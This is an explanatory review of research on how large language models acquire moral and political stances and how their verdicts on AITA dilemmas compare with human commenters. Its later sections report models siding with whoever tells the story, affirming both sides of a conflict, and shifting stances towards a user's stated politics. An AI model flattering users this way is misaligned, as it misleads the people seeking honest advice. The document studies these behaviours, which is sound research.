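A model could learn which considerations matter in moral argument without taking a side. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested when this knowledge appears by comparing seven base models with their post-trained versions. It used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

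A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for about 200 short scenarios for each moral concern, such as scenarios about cruelty for the concern of care. They subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction for each concern. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a concern lay further along its direction than posts without that label.

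All 35 combinations of base model and concern showed some separation. In some, it was only slightly better than chance, and the researchers chose the layer of each model where it was largest. Still, the consistency across models is good evidence that base models distinguish these concerns before post-training.

Post-training then sharpened the distinction for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but blurred the distinctions for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers pushed a model's internal numbers along the direction for one concern, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted towards that concern.

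None of this measures stances on contested moral questions. Both sides of the assisted dying debate appeal to care, one to end suffering and the other to protect vulnerable patients, so a model that recognises the appeal could support either conclusion. Testing models on Reddit posts also doesn't show that they learned these distinctions from Reddit, since novels, sermons and newspaper columns express the same concerns.

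Post-training can also change which values a model applies. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test in which people's social roles make conflicting demands, compared the stages of OLMo 2. In family dilemmas, the share of responses that prioritised benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) rose from 37% in the base model to 64% after fine-tuning and 83% in the finished assistant. The base model could presumably already recognise benevolence, but it prioritised other values more often.

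### Whether pretraining or fine-tuning settles a stance

Ceron and colleagues suggest that a model's stances already match its data after pretraining, whereas Bhatia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely sets them. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose 30% of a base model's answers support immigration, 20% oppose it and 50% are neutral, and fine-tuning on cautious answers changes these figures to 12%, 8% and 80%. Supportive answers still outnumber opposing ones by three to two, so the model leans the same way as before. But many more of its answers are now neutral, so a user would find the assistant very different.

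Bhatia and colleagues asked open questions that leave room for a neutral answer, which makes their method better at detecting a shift to neutrality. Ceron and colleagues scored agreement and disagreement with statements, which is better for detecting a change of sides. Base models also follow instructions poorly, which may make their stances look weaker than they are.

Olmo 3's pretraining and post-training data lean the same way, so we can't tell from them which stage has more influence when the two conflict. Liu and colleagues tested a conflict, but between two rounds of post-training. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced dataset removed an existing lean, however strong. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data left much of the lean, and removing a strong lean with this method took a clear majority of opposing answers.

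The stage of training at which a model acquires a political lean can affect how easily its answers change later, and asking the finished model for its stance wouldn't reveal this difference. Liu and colleagues tried five ways of changing the answers of models that favoured Republican positions. When the models had leaned that way from the first stage, each intervention flipped between 0% and 20% of answers on average. When they had started out neutral and acquired the lean in the second stage, the range was 2% to 36%.

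Pretraining probably gives a model a lean that tends to persist when later training data agree with it or don't address the subject. Fine-tuning can replace that lean if enough examples favor a different view, and it can easily make a model more neutral or more emphatic. An assistant that declines to take sides on assisted dying may therefore have a base model with a clear lean. If an assistant does take a side, it may have learned that position from a few thousand fine-tuning examples rather than from the millions of documents used in pretraining.

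### Whether post-training data match the model's stances

A second conflict concerns the post-training data. Ceron and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between these data and Olmo 3's stances, while Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation for OLMo. But Xu and colleagues had very little relevant data, since only 15 of the 32 court cases had relevant documents in the fine-tuning data and only 10 had any in the preference data.

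With ten cases, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant by the usual standard, and with fifteen, about 0.51. OLMo's correlations with its pretraining corpus were 0.57 and 0.63, so the test could easily have missed a link of similar strength with the post-training data, and the negative result is no evidence that those data don't matter.

The positive result is also less informative than it seems, because the fine-tuned model would probably have matched the example answers fairly well even if they had taught it nothing about politics. Olmo 3 already had a correlation of 0.92 with its data before fine-tuning, and the example answers lean the same way as the pretraining corpus. The experiments by Bhatia and colleagues are better evidence, because they gave the same base model different example answers and obtained different stances.

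### How much of this comes from voted forums

The overall lean of a model's training text probably influences the model's political stances, and forum text can contribute to that lean. None of these studies measured how much it contributes, because none separated forum text from the rest. Falcon2's training data included text from two voted forums, Reddit and Hacker News, but Ceron and colleagues sampled only RefinedWeb. Xu and colleagues came closest, since about 3% of Dolma is Reddit posts and comments, and the comments had passed a vote threshold. However, they did not report the stances of those documents separately.

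A forum's share of the text on a topic matters more than its share of the whole corpus. Suppose the rest of the corpus is evenly split on assisted dying, and a vote threshold raises the majority among a forum's comments from 60% to 85%, as in the strictest version of the divided forum example. The threshold then shifts the balance of the corpus's text on assisted dying by 0.75 percentage points if the forum supplies 3% of that text, and by 7.5 points if it supplies 30%. Forums might well supply a large share of the text on everyday dilemmas like those on AITA, and a much smaller share of the text on Supreme Court cases.

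News sites alone could produce much of the leftward lean in these corpora, so the lean is not evidence of Reddit's influence, even though Reddit's users lean Democratic. Ceron and colleagues also looked at documents from 94 of the most visited US news outlets, 74 of which published more left-leaning than right-leaning articles. In the three corpora that record web addresses, those 74 supplied between 80% and 86% of the documents from the 94 outlets.

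The effect of the votes behind quality filters is just as hard to trace. The developers of Olmo 3 filtered the web pages in its corpus, Dolma 3, with a classifier trained partly on upvoted answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive. Dolma 3 has a lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents than RefinedWeb or the Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the corpora. This comparison gives no sign that the filter pushed Dolma 3 to the left, but the corpora differ in too many other ways for a fair test.

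Tracing a model's wording back to its training text gives little evidence of how much each stage of training influenced its answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo 2 for phrases from the model's answers to moral test questions. For answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. But a larger dataset will contain more matches for almost any phrase. Judging by the file sizes that Ceron and colleagues list for a smaller OLMo 2 model, the post-training data are only about 0.01% of the size of the pretraining data, so 2.8% is a surprisingly large share.

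More than 90% of the matching documents came from the web pages of DataComp-LM, which Li and colleagues selected with the help of upvoted Reddit answers, so votes helped select most of the text that the search found. But only about 3% of the words in the model's answers were part of exact matches, and according to the study, a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgment. If an assistant's argument about assisted dying resembles a popular Reddit comment, the model may have learned it from that comment, from one of the many other places the argument appears, or from example answers that another model wrote.

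## Whether models repeat the majority or go beyond it

When commenters disagree about whether someone acted wrongly, a language model usually favours one verdict more heavily than they do. This narrowing is the best documented of the three things critics mean by an "extreme" moral answer. There is much less evidence that models take positions few people hold, or that they copy a forum's harsh tone. Most research on narrowing uses AITA, where each dilemma comes with many human verdicts. That research therefore concerns judgments of personal conduct rather than stances on questions such as abortion.

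### Clear cases and close calls

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with AITA commenters. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o mini retell them without the forum's jargon, to make models less likely to recognise a thread from their training data. They kept only the 7% of posts whose retellings GPT-4o mini never identified as coming from AITA. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, an average of 32 each. They counted NTA as "acceptable" and YTA as "unacceptable", and dropped the other codes.

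Each model judged each dilemma as many times as commenters had. The gap is the difference between the share of commenters who called the behaviour acceptable and the share of the model's answers that did. If 60% of commenters and 90% of the model's answers called it acceptable, the gap is 0.30. The table gives each model's average gap at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, every model's average gap was 0.03 to 0.12 wider.

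| Model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| o1 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.34 |

An average gap of 0.25 is hard to interpret on its own. The dilemmas are split almost evenly across five levels of consensus, so a model that always gave the majority's verdict would have an average gap of about 0.25, as would a model that gave each verdict half the time.

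| Consensus level | Gap if a model always gives the majority's verdict | Gap if a model gives each verdict half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The real models behaved more like one that always repeats the majority. They matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, but much less well when people were split. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap was about 0.34 for the GPT models. If commenters split evenly, a model with that gap gives one of the verdicts 84% of the time. The GPT models were therefore more one-sided than the commenters, but still occasionally gave the other verdict.

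When commenters are evenly divided on a dilemma, any gap between their judgments and a model's means narrowing, because no model can be less one-sided than 50/50. On other dilemmas, a gap doesn't always mean narrowing. If 70% of commenters call a decision acceptable, a model that calls it acceptable in every answer has a gap of 0.30. A model that calls it acceptable in 40% of its answers has the same gap, but it is less one-sided than the commenters and leans the other way.

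On the most divided dilemmas, the models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable", so they weren't simply exaggerating the majority view. If 55% of commenters fault a poster but a model calls the behaviour acceptable in 80 of 100 answers, its answers favour the minority view and are also more one-sided than the thread.

### What the comparison with commenters leaves open

Russo and colleagues counted comments rather than votes. In the strictest version of the divided forum example, a model that perfectly learned the 85/15 split left by the vote threshold would match its training text but have a gap of 0.25 with the commenters, who split 60/40. We would therefore expect narrowing if votes had selected a model's training text. However, low sampling temperatures and reward optimisation can also produce it, and we can't distinguish these causes by comparing finished models with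 commenters.

The commenters are also an imperfect standard, because many of them had read other comments first. If reading them made the thread more one-sided, as the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests, the models might look even more one-sided compared with the same people's independent judgments. The AITA majority also doesn't represent everyone's views. Judging from the experiment's figures, roughly 30% to 40% of participants' first verdicts went against it, though Chen and colleagues had deliberately included many controversial posts.

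The retellings could have widened the gap in another way, since the models judged the retold dilemmas while the people had judged the originals. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a language model rewrite AITA posts without the forum's language, in either the first or the third person. Other models changed their verdicts in 24% of cases. Most of these changes probably affect close calls, where Russo and colleagues found the widest gaps.

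Russo and colleagues told models to answer as Reddit users who discuss moral dilemmas, but this did not restore the forum's range of opinion. When they varied the imaginary users' age and gender to match the real commenters, the average gap was 0.29. When they inferred each commenter's age, gender and politics from the subreddits where that person had posted, it was 0.27. The best models had smaller gaps with no persona. A base model might respond to such cues differently, but the comparison didn't include one.

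### Fewer reasons for the same verdicts

Models also draw on fewer reasons than commenters do. Russo and colleagues used software to identify the moral values in the explanations that people and models gave, then grouped those values into 60 categories.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
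| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| The ten commonest values for each | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Models and people shared nine of their ten most common values, but models returned to the same few considerations far more often. People mentioned some values more than models did, including inclusivity and communication. The difference was largest on dilemmas that divided opinion, where people, but not models, drew on a greater variety of values.

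Part of this difference is unsurprising, because a thread contains the reasons of dozens of people with different experiences, whereas one model wrote all of its explanations in response to the same prompt, which asked it to be concise. But a person who asks an assistant for advice also gets explanations from a single model. They will hear about autonomy repeatedly and may never hear a consideration that one commenter in twenty would have raised.

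### Different models, different verdicts

Models that had all absorbed the same AITA majority should mostly agree with one another. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested three models on the 1,000 most divided of 3,272 posts. Before seeing each other's answers, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 66% of the posts. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with each of them on only about 53%.

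The models also differed in how often they blamed the poster. GPT-4.1 answered NTA on 79% of the posts in one run and 85% in another. The figure was about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, which answered YTA on about a third of the posts. Because the researchers chose posts that had split the commenters, GPT-4.1's tendency to answer NTA is hard to explain as copying AITA opinion.

Each model was much more consistent with itself than with other models. On all the posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected, not just the divided ones, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 87%. Agreement between two different models averaged 71%. The sampling temperature of 0.4 explains part of each model's consistency with itself.

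Russo and colleagues tried to recover the range of human opinion by drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model. The average gap fell to 0.22, barely better than the 0.23 of o1 alone, and it was still about 0.3 on the most divided dilemmas. The models evidently don't disagree with one another along the same lines as people do.

### Biases that forum text doesn't readily explain

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 for omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when it is no better than acting. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

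The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of the question's wording. In one experiment, the researchers adapted dilemmas from AITA and asked about both an action and its opposite, such as helping a roommate and not helping. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

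This bias matters for AITA because answering "no" to "Am I the asshole?" clears the poster, so a model could look lenient even if its answer didn't depend on the poster's conduct. The bias can't fully explain the models' leniency, though, because Russo and colleagues asked for "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and still found that models favoured "acceptable" on divided dilemmas.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases. The pretrained version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. This is good evidence against forum text as the cause of these two biases, since the pretrained version had already learned from the corpus. A pretrained model's answers may be so erratic that a bias is hard to detect, but this is less of a concern with Centaur. The comparison covers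 only one family of models.

A later paper questions whether the preference for "no" is a moral bias at all. Its title states the conclusion: *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026). It describes the probability of an answer as

P = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here θ is the model's moral leaning, m is its susceptibility to the framing, and s determines how decisively it answers. Suppose θ = 0.5, m = 1 and s = 0.5. With one framing the probability is 95%, and with the opposite framing it is 27%. If the leaning is stronger, with θ = 2, the two figures are almost 100% and 88%, so the same susceptibility no longer changes the verdict. Researchers who ask a question in only one way can't separate θ from m.

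*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures omission bias in eight models by framing the same dilemma in opposite ways. In one scenario, a friend could euthanise a badly injured deer. One version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other asks whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer live in one case and die in the other, so it is biased towards inaction rather than towards either outcome. A model that answers "yes" to both has an action bias.

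| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Within each family, the larger model had less omission bias, so the largest current models may have less than those Cheung and colleagues tested. Simulated advocates of five moral philosophies disagreed on each of the 218 scenarios. Omission bias averaged 30% on these, compared with about 12% on a sample of the scenarios that Lee and colleagues had left out, so it seems to affect contested questions most. The study included no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

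### Taking the storyteller's side

Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking, which can lead them to depart from the forum majority. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models responded to AITA conflicts told from opposing perspectives. In nearly half of the cases, the models affirmed both sides. If the majority blamed only one side, repeating its verdict can't explain this, because affirming both sides contradicts that verdict.

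AITA may still have contributed to the tendency. Commenters also hear only the poster's account, and 63% of the verdicts that Russo and colleagues collected were NTA. If the other party had told the story, many commenters might have cleared that person instead. The model could have first learned from forums to accept the narrator's account, and post-training could then have strengthened that tendency.

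This leniency depends heavily on how the question is asked. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict in a fixed format, models blamed only the narrator in 38% of cases. When the models received the story alone, with no instruction to judge, they did so in 9% of cases, and 21% of the answers contained no verdict. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. Ordinary users are more likely to see answers like these than the coded verdicts researchers usually collect.

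*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) has a language model score assistants' answers, with explicit rules for distinguishing sympathy from a favourable verdict. If a poster asks whether it would be wrong to send an angry email, telling them they weren't wrong to feel annoyed doesn't count as NTA. An answer that excuses the feeling but criticises the act may count as mixed. Studies with looser rules could overestimate how often assistants side with the user.

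### Comparisons with the public

Researchers have compared models with the public less often than with forum commenters, at least on moral questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), an influential early comparison, found systematic gaps between models' answers and public opinion surveys, according to the summary in *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). The models it tested are long outdated. In a more recent comparison on US Supreme Court cases, Xu and colleagues also found that most models didn't reliably track public support.

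Cheung and colleagues offer a more direct comparison on moral dilemmas because one of their experiments used a representative US sample. The models chose altruistic options more often than people did. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when they could help by carrying on as before. A study that asked only one kind of question could therefore make the models seem either to match the public or to be almost unanimous on something that divides people.

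Models can also be nearly unanimous on public controversies. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested five models on 107 issues that an educational website presents as debates. They then tested four more models on the ten issues that most divided the first five. The issues range from abortion and drone warfare to whether golf is a sport, so only some are moral. Each model answered neutral questions about each issue 90 times, choosing between two positions.

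In 39% of the 575 combinations of model and issue, the model took the same side in at least 95% of its answers. All five models were this consistent on 21 issues, including school book bans and employer vaccine mandates. But they disagreed sharply on 12 others, where the most supportive model chose a position at least 80 percentage points more often than the least supportive one.

These results suggest narrowing but don't establish it, because Triedman and Shmatikov didn't compare the answers with a survey. An issue can appear on a debate website even if most of the public agrees about it. The questions also offered no neutral option, which can make a slight preference look like a firm conviction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes declined to choose, including in 38% of its answers about legalising abortion.

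The closest thing to an up-to-date follow-up is a study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and took their neutral questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. But they measured how much each model's political stances changed with the wording, not how closely its answers matched those of voters, so it is unclear whether the newest models reflect the public's split on abortion or assisted dying more closely than earlier models did.

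### Unusual positions and harsh language

Language models show little sign of holding moral positions that almost nobody shares. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. Like people, the models mostly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They sometimes seemed more uncompromising about these preferences than people are, which suggests a narrower range of views rather than unusual ones. Even that conclusion is shaky, because *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that earlier results of this kind didn't hold up when the prompts changed slightly.

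A model can express odd positions when a researcher asks it for a number without context. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, asked GPT-4.1 mini to rate the wrongness of ten acts from 0 to 100. It rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing, especially when the earlier conversation implied that the user was a judge or a debt collector. Few people would agree with this ranking, but it may be an artefact of the method, because the model rated each act in a separate conversation and never compared the two.

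Van Nuenen and Sachdeva observed supportive and often hedged advice, which is very different in tone from AITA's "You're the Asshole". None of these studies counted insults in both models' answers and comments on the same dilemmas. Still, post-trained assistants don't usually seem to sound like an angry forum, even when they are more one-sided than its members.

### How far verdicts depend on the question

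Comparing a model's verdicts with any majority's is only as reliable as the model's verdicts themselves. To test that reliability, van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 2,939 AITA posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, and then changed either the text of the posts or the instructions, using a smaller sample for the instructions.

| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
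| None (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A small, morally irrelevant edit | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| A new point of view, without AITA's language | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Small edits made no more difference than asking the same question again. Changing the point of view or the instructions made much more difference, although these changes added no moral evidence. The 55% figure partly reflects the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into five verdicts. Two people sorting a sample agreed on only 66% of the answers, but on 89% when they judged only whether the answer blamed the narrator.

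When narrators added that they didn't think they had done anything wrong, models became slightly more likely to blame them, which was the opposite of the intended effect. Models also blamed narrators more often when the story mentioned that other people had criticised them, much as Chen and colleagues' participants responded to the views of strangers.

Verdicts were least stable on close calls. Changing the text changed 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, compared with 9% of verdicts against the other party. So a model's answers can narrow and still be unstable. It may give the same answer 30 times in a row to one version of a dilemma that divides people, and the opposite answer 30 times in a row to another version.

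On political questions, loaded vocabulary can have a similar effect. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues replaced one political side's terms, such as "undocumented migrants", with the other side's, such as "illegal immigrants". On average, the models' stances moved 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side that uses the replacement term. Closed models changed sides in 4.2% of comparisons and open-weight models in 16.9%. The closed models differed widely, with GPT-6 Luna changing sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice comparisons and Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1%.

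The models' stances also shifted with the user's stated politics. When an invented biography described the user as liberal rather than conservative, the stance moved by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. A model may therefore agree with most liberals when a liberal asks and move towards the view of most conservatives when a conservative does. This could come from associations in the training text, from post-training that rewards agreeing with users, or from both. The study wasn't designed to separate these causes.

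Arguments can move a model even further. Triedman and Shmatikov gave Claude 3.5 Haiku published arguments about whether to take down historic statues. Without them, its answers split evenly. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always criticised the Affordable Care Act after reading only arguments against it, but adding a single argument in favour reduced criticism to 7% of answers. An assistant that searches the web may therefore take its stance on a controversy largely from whichever pages it finds, including forum threads.

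Models tend to converge when they see each other's verdicts. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, pairs of models agreed on 83% to 91% of the divided dilemmas within four rounds. Which model changed its verdict depended on the debate format. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in at most 3% of debates, while its opponents revised theirs in 28% to 41%. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 often conformed to the verdict it had just read. A system that combines several models could therefore make a dilemma that divides people look settled, and the verdict could depend partly on which model answers first.

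Larger models resist some irrelevant influences. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, emotionally charged stories, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. On AITA posts, unpleasant stories made three small models more likely to answer that everyone was at fault, but had no significant effect on GPT-4.1.

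### Remedies that researchers have tested

Russo and colleagues made the most successful attempt to match the range of human verdicts. For each topic, such as family or work, they estimated how often commenters appeal to each of the 60 values. Before each answer, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge the dilemma by them, so one answer might weigh honesty and loyalty and the next freedom.

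With these value profiles, the average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and the ten most common values fell from 82% of mentions to 51%. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The 0.05 is surprisingly low because, with 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would show an average gap of about 0.07 by chance, unless the divided dilemmas had many more verdicts than the rest. The improvement is probably real, but its size needs confirmation.

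The method also depends on knowing which values people appeal to. Russo and colleagues estimated this from the commenters whose verdicts they were trying to match, so the profiles reproduce the diversity of AITA commenters rather than that of the public. Profiles based on the six broad concerns of moral foundations theory brought no improvement, which suggests that profiles need more specific values to help.

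Simpler instructions help with some problems. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and made their answers more consistent, though it sometimes made the models favour action instead. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, models that explained themselves before giving a verdict were somewhat more likely to share the blame or to blame nobody. But models trained to reason at length still changed 19% of their verdicts when the question's format changed.

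Even a model that reproduced a 60/40 split exactly would show most users only one side, because most people ask once. Russo and colleagues suggest that an assistant could instead set out several moral views in one answer. On a question such as assisted dying, the user would learn more from that than from a single verdict drawn at random in proportion to the split.
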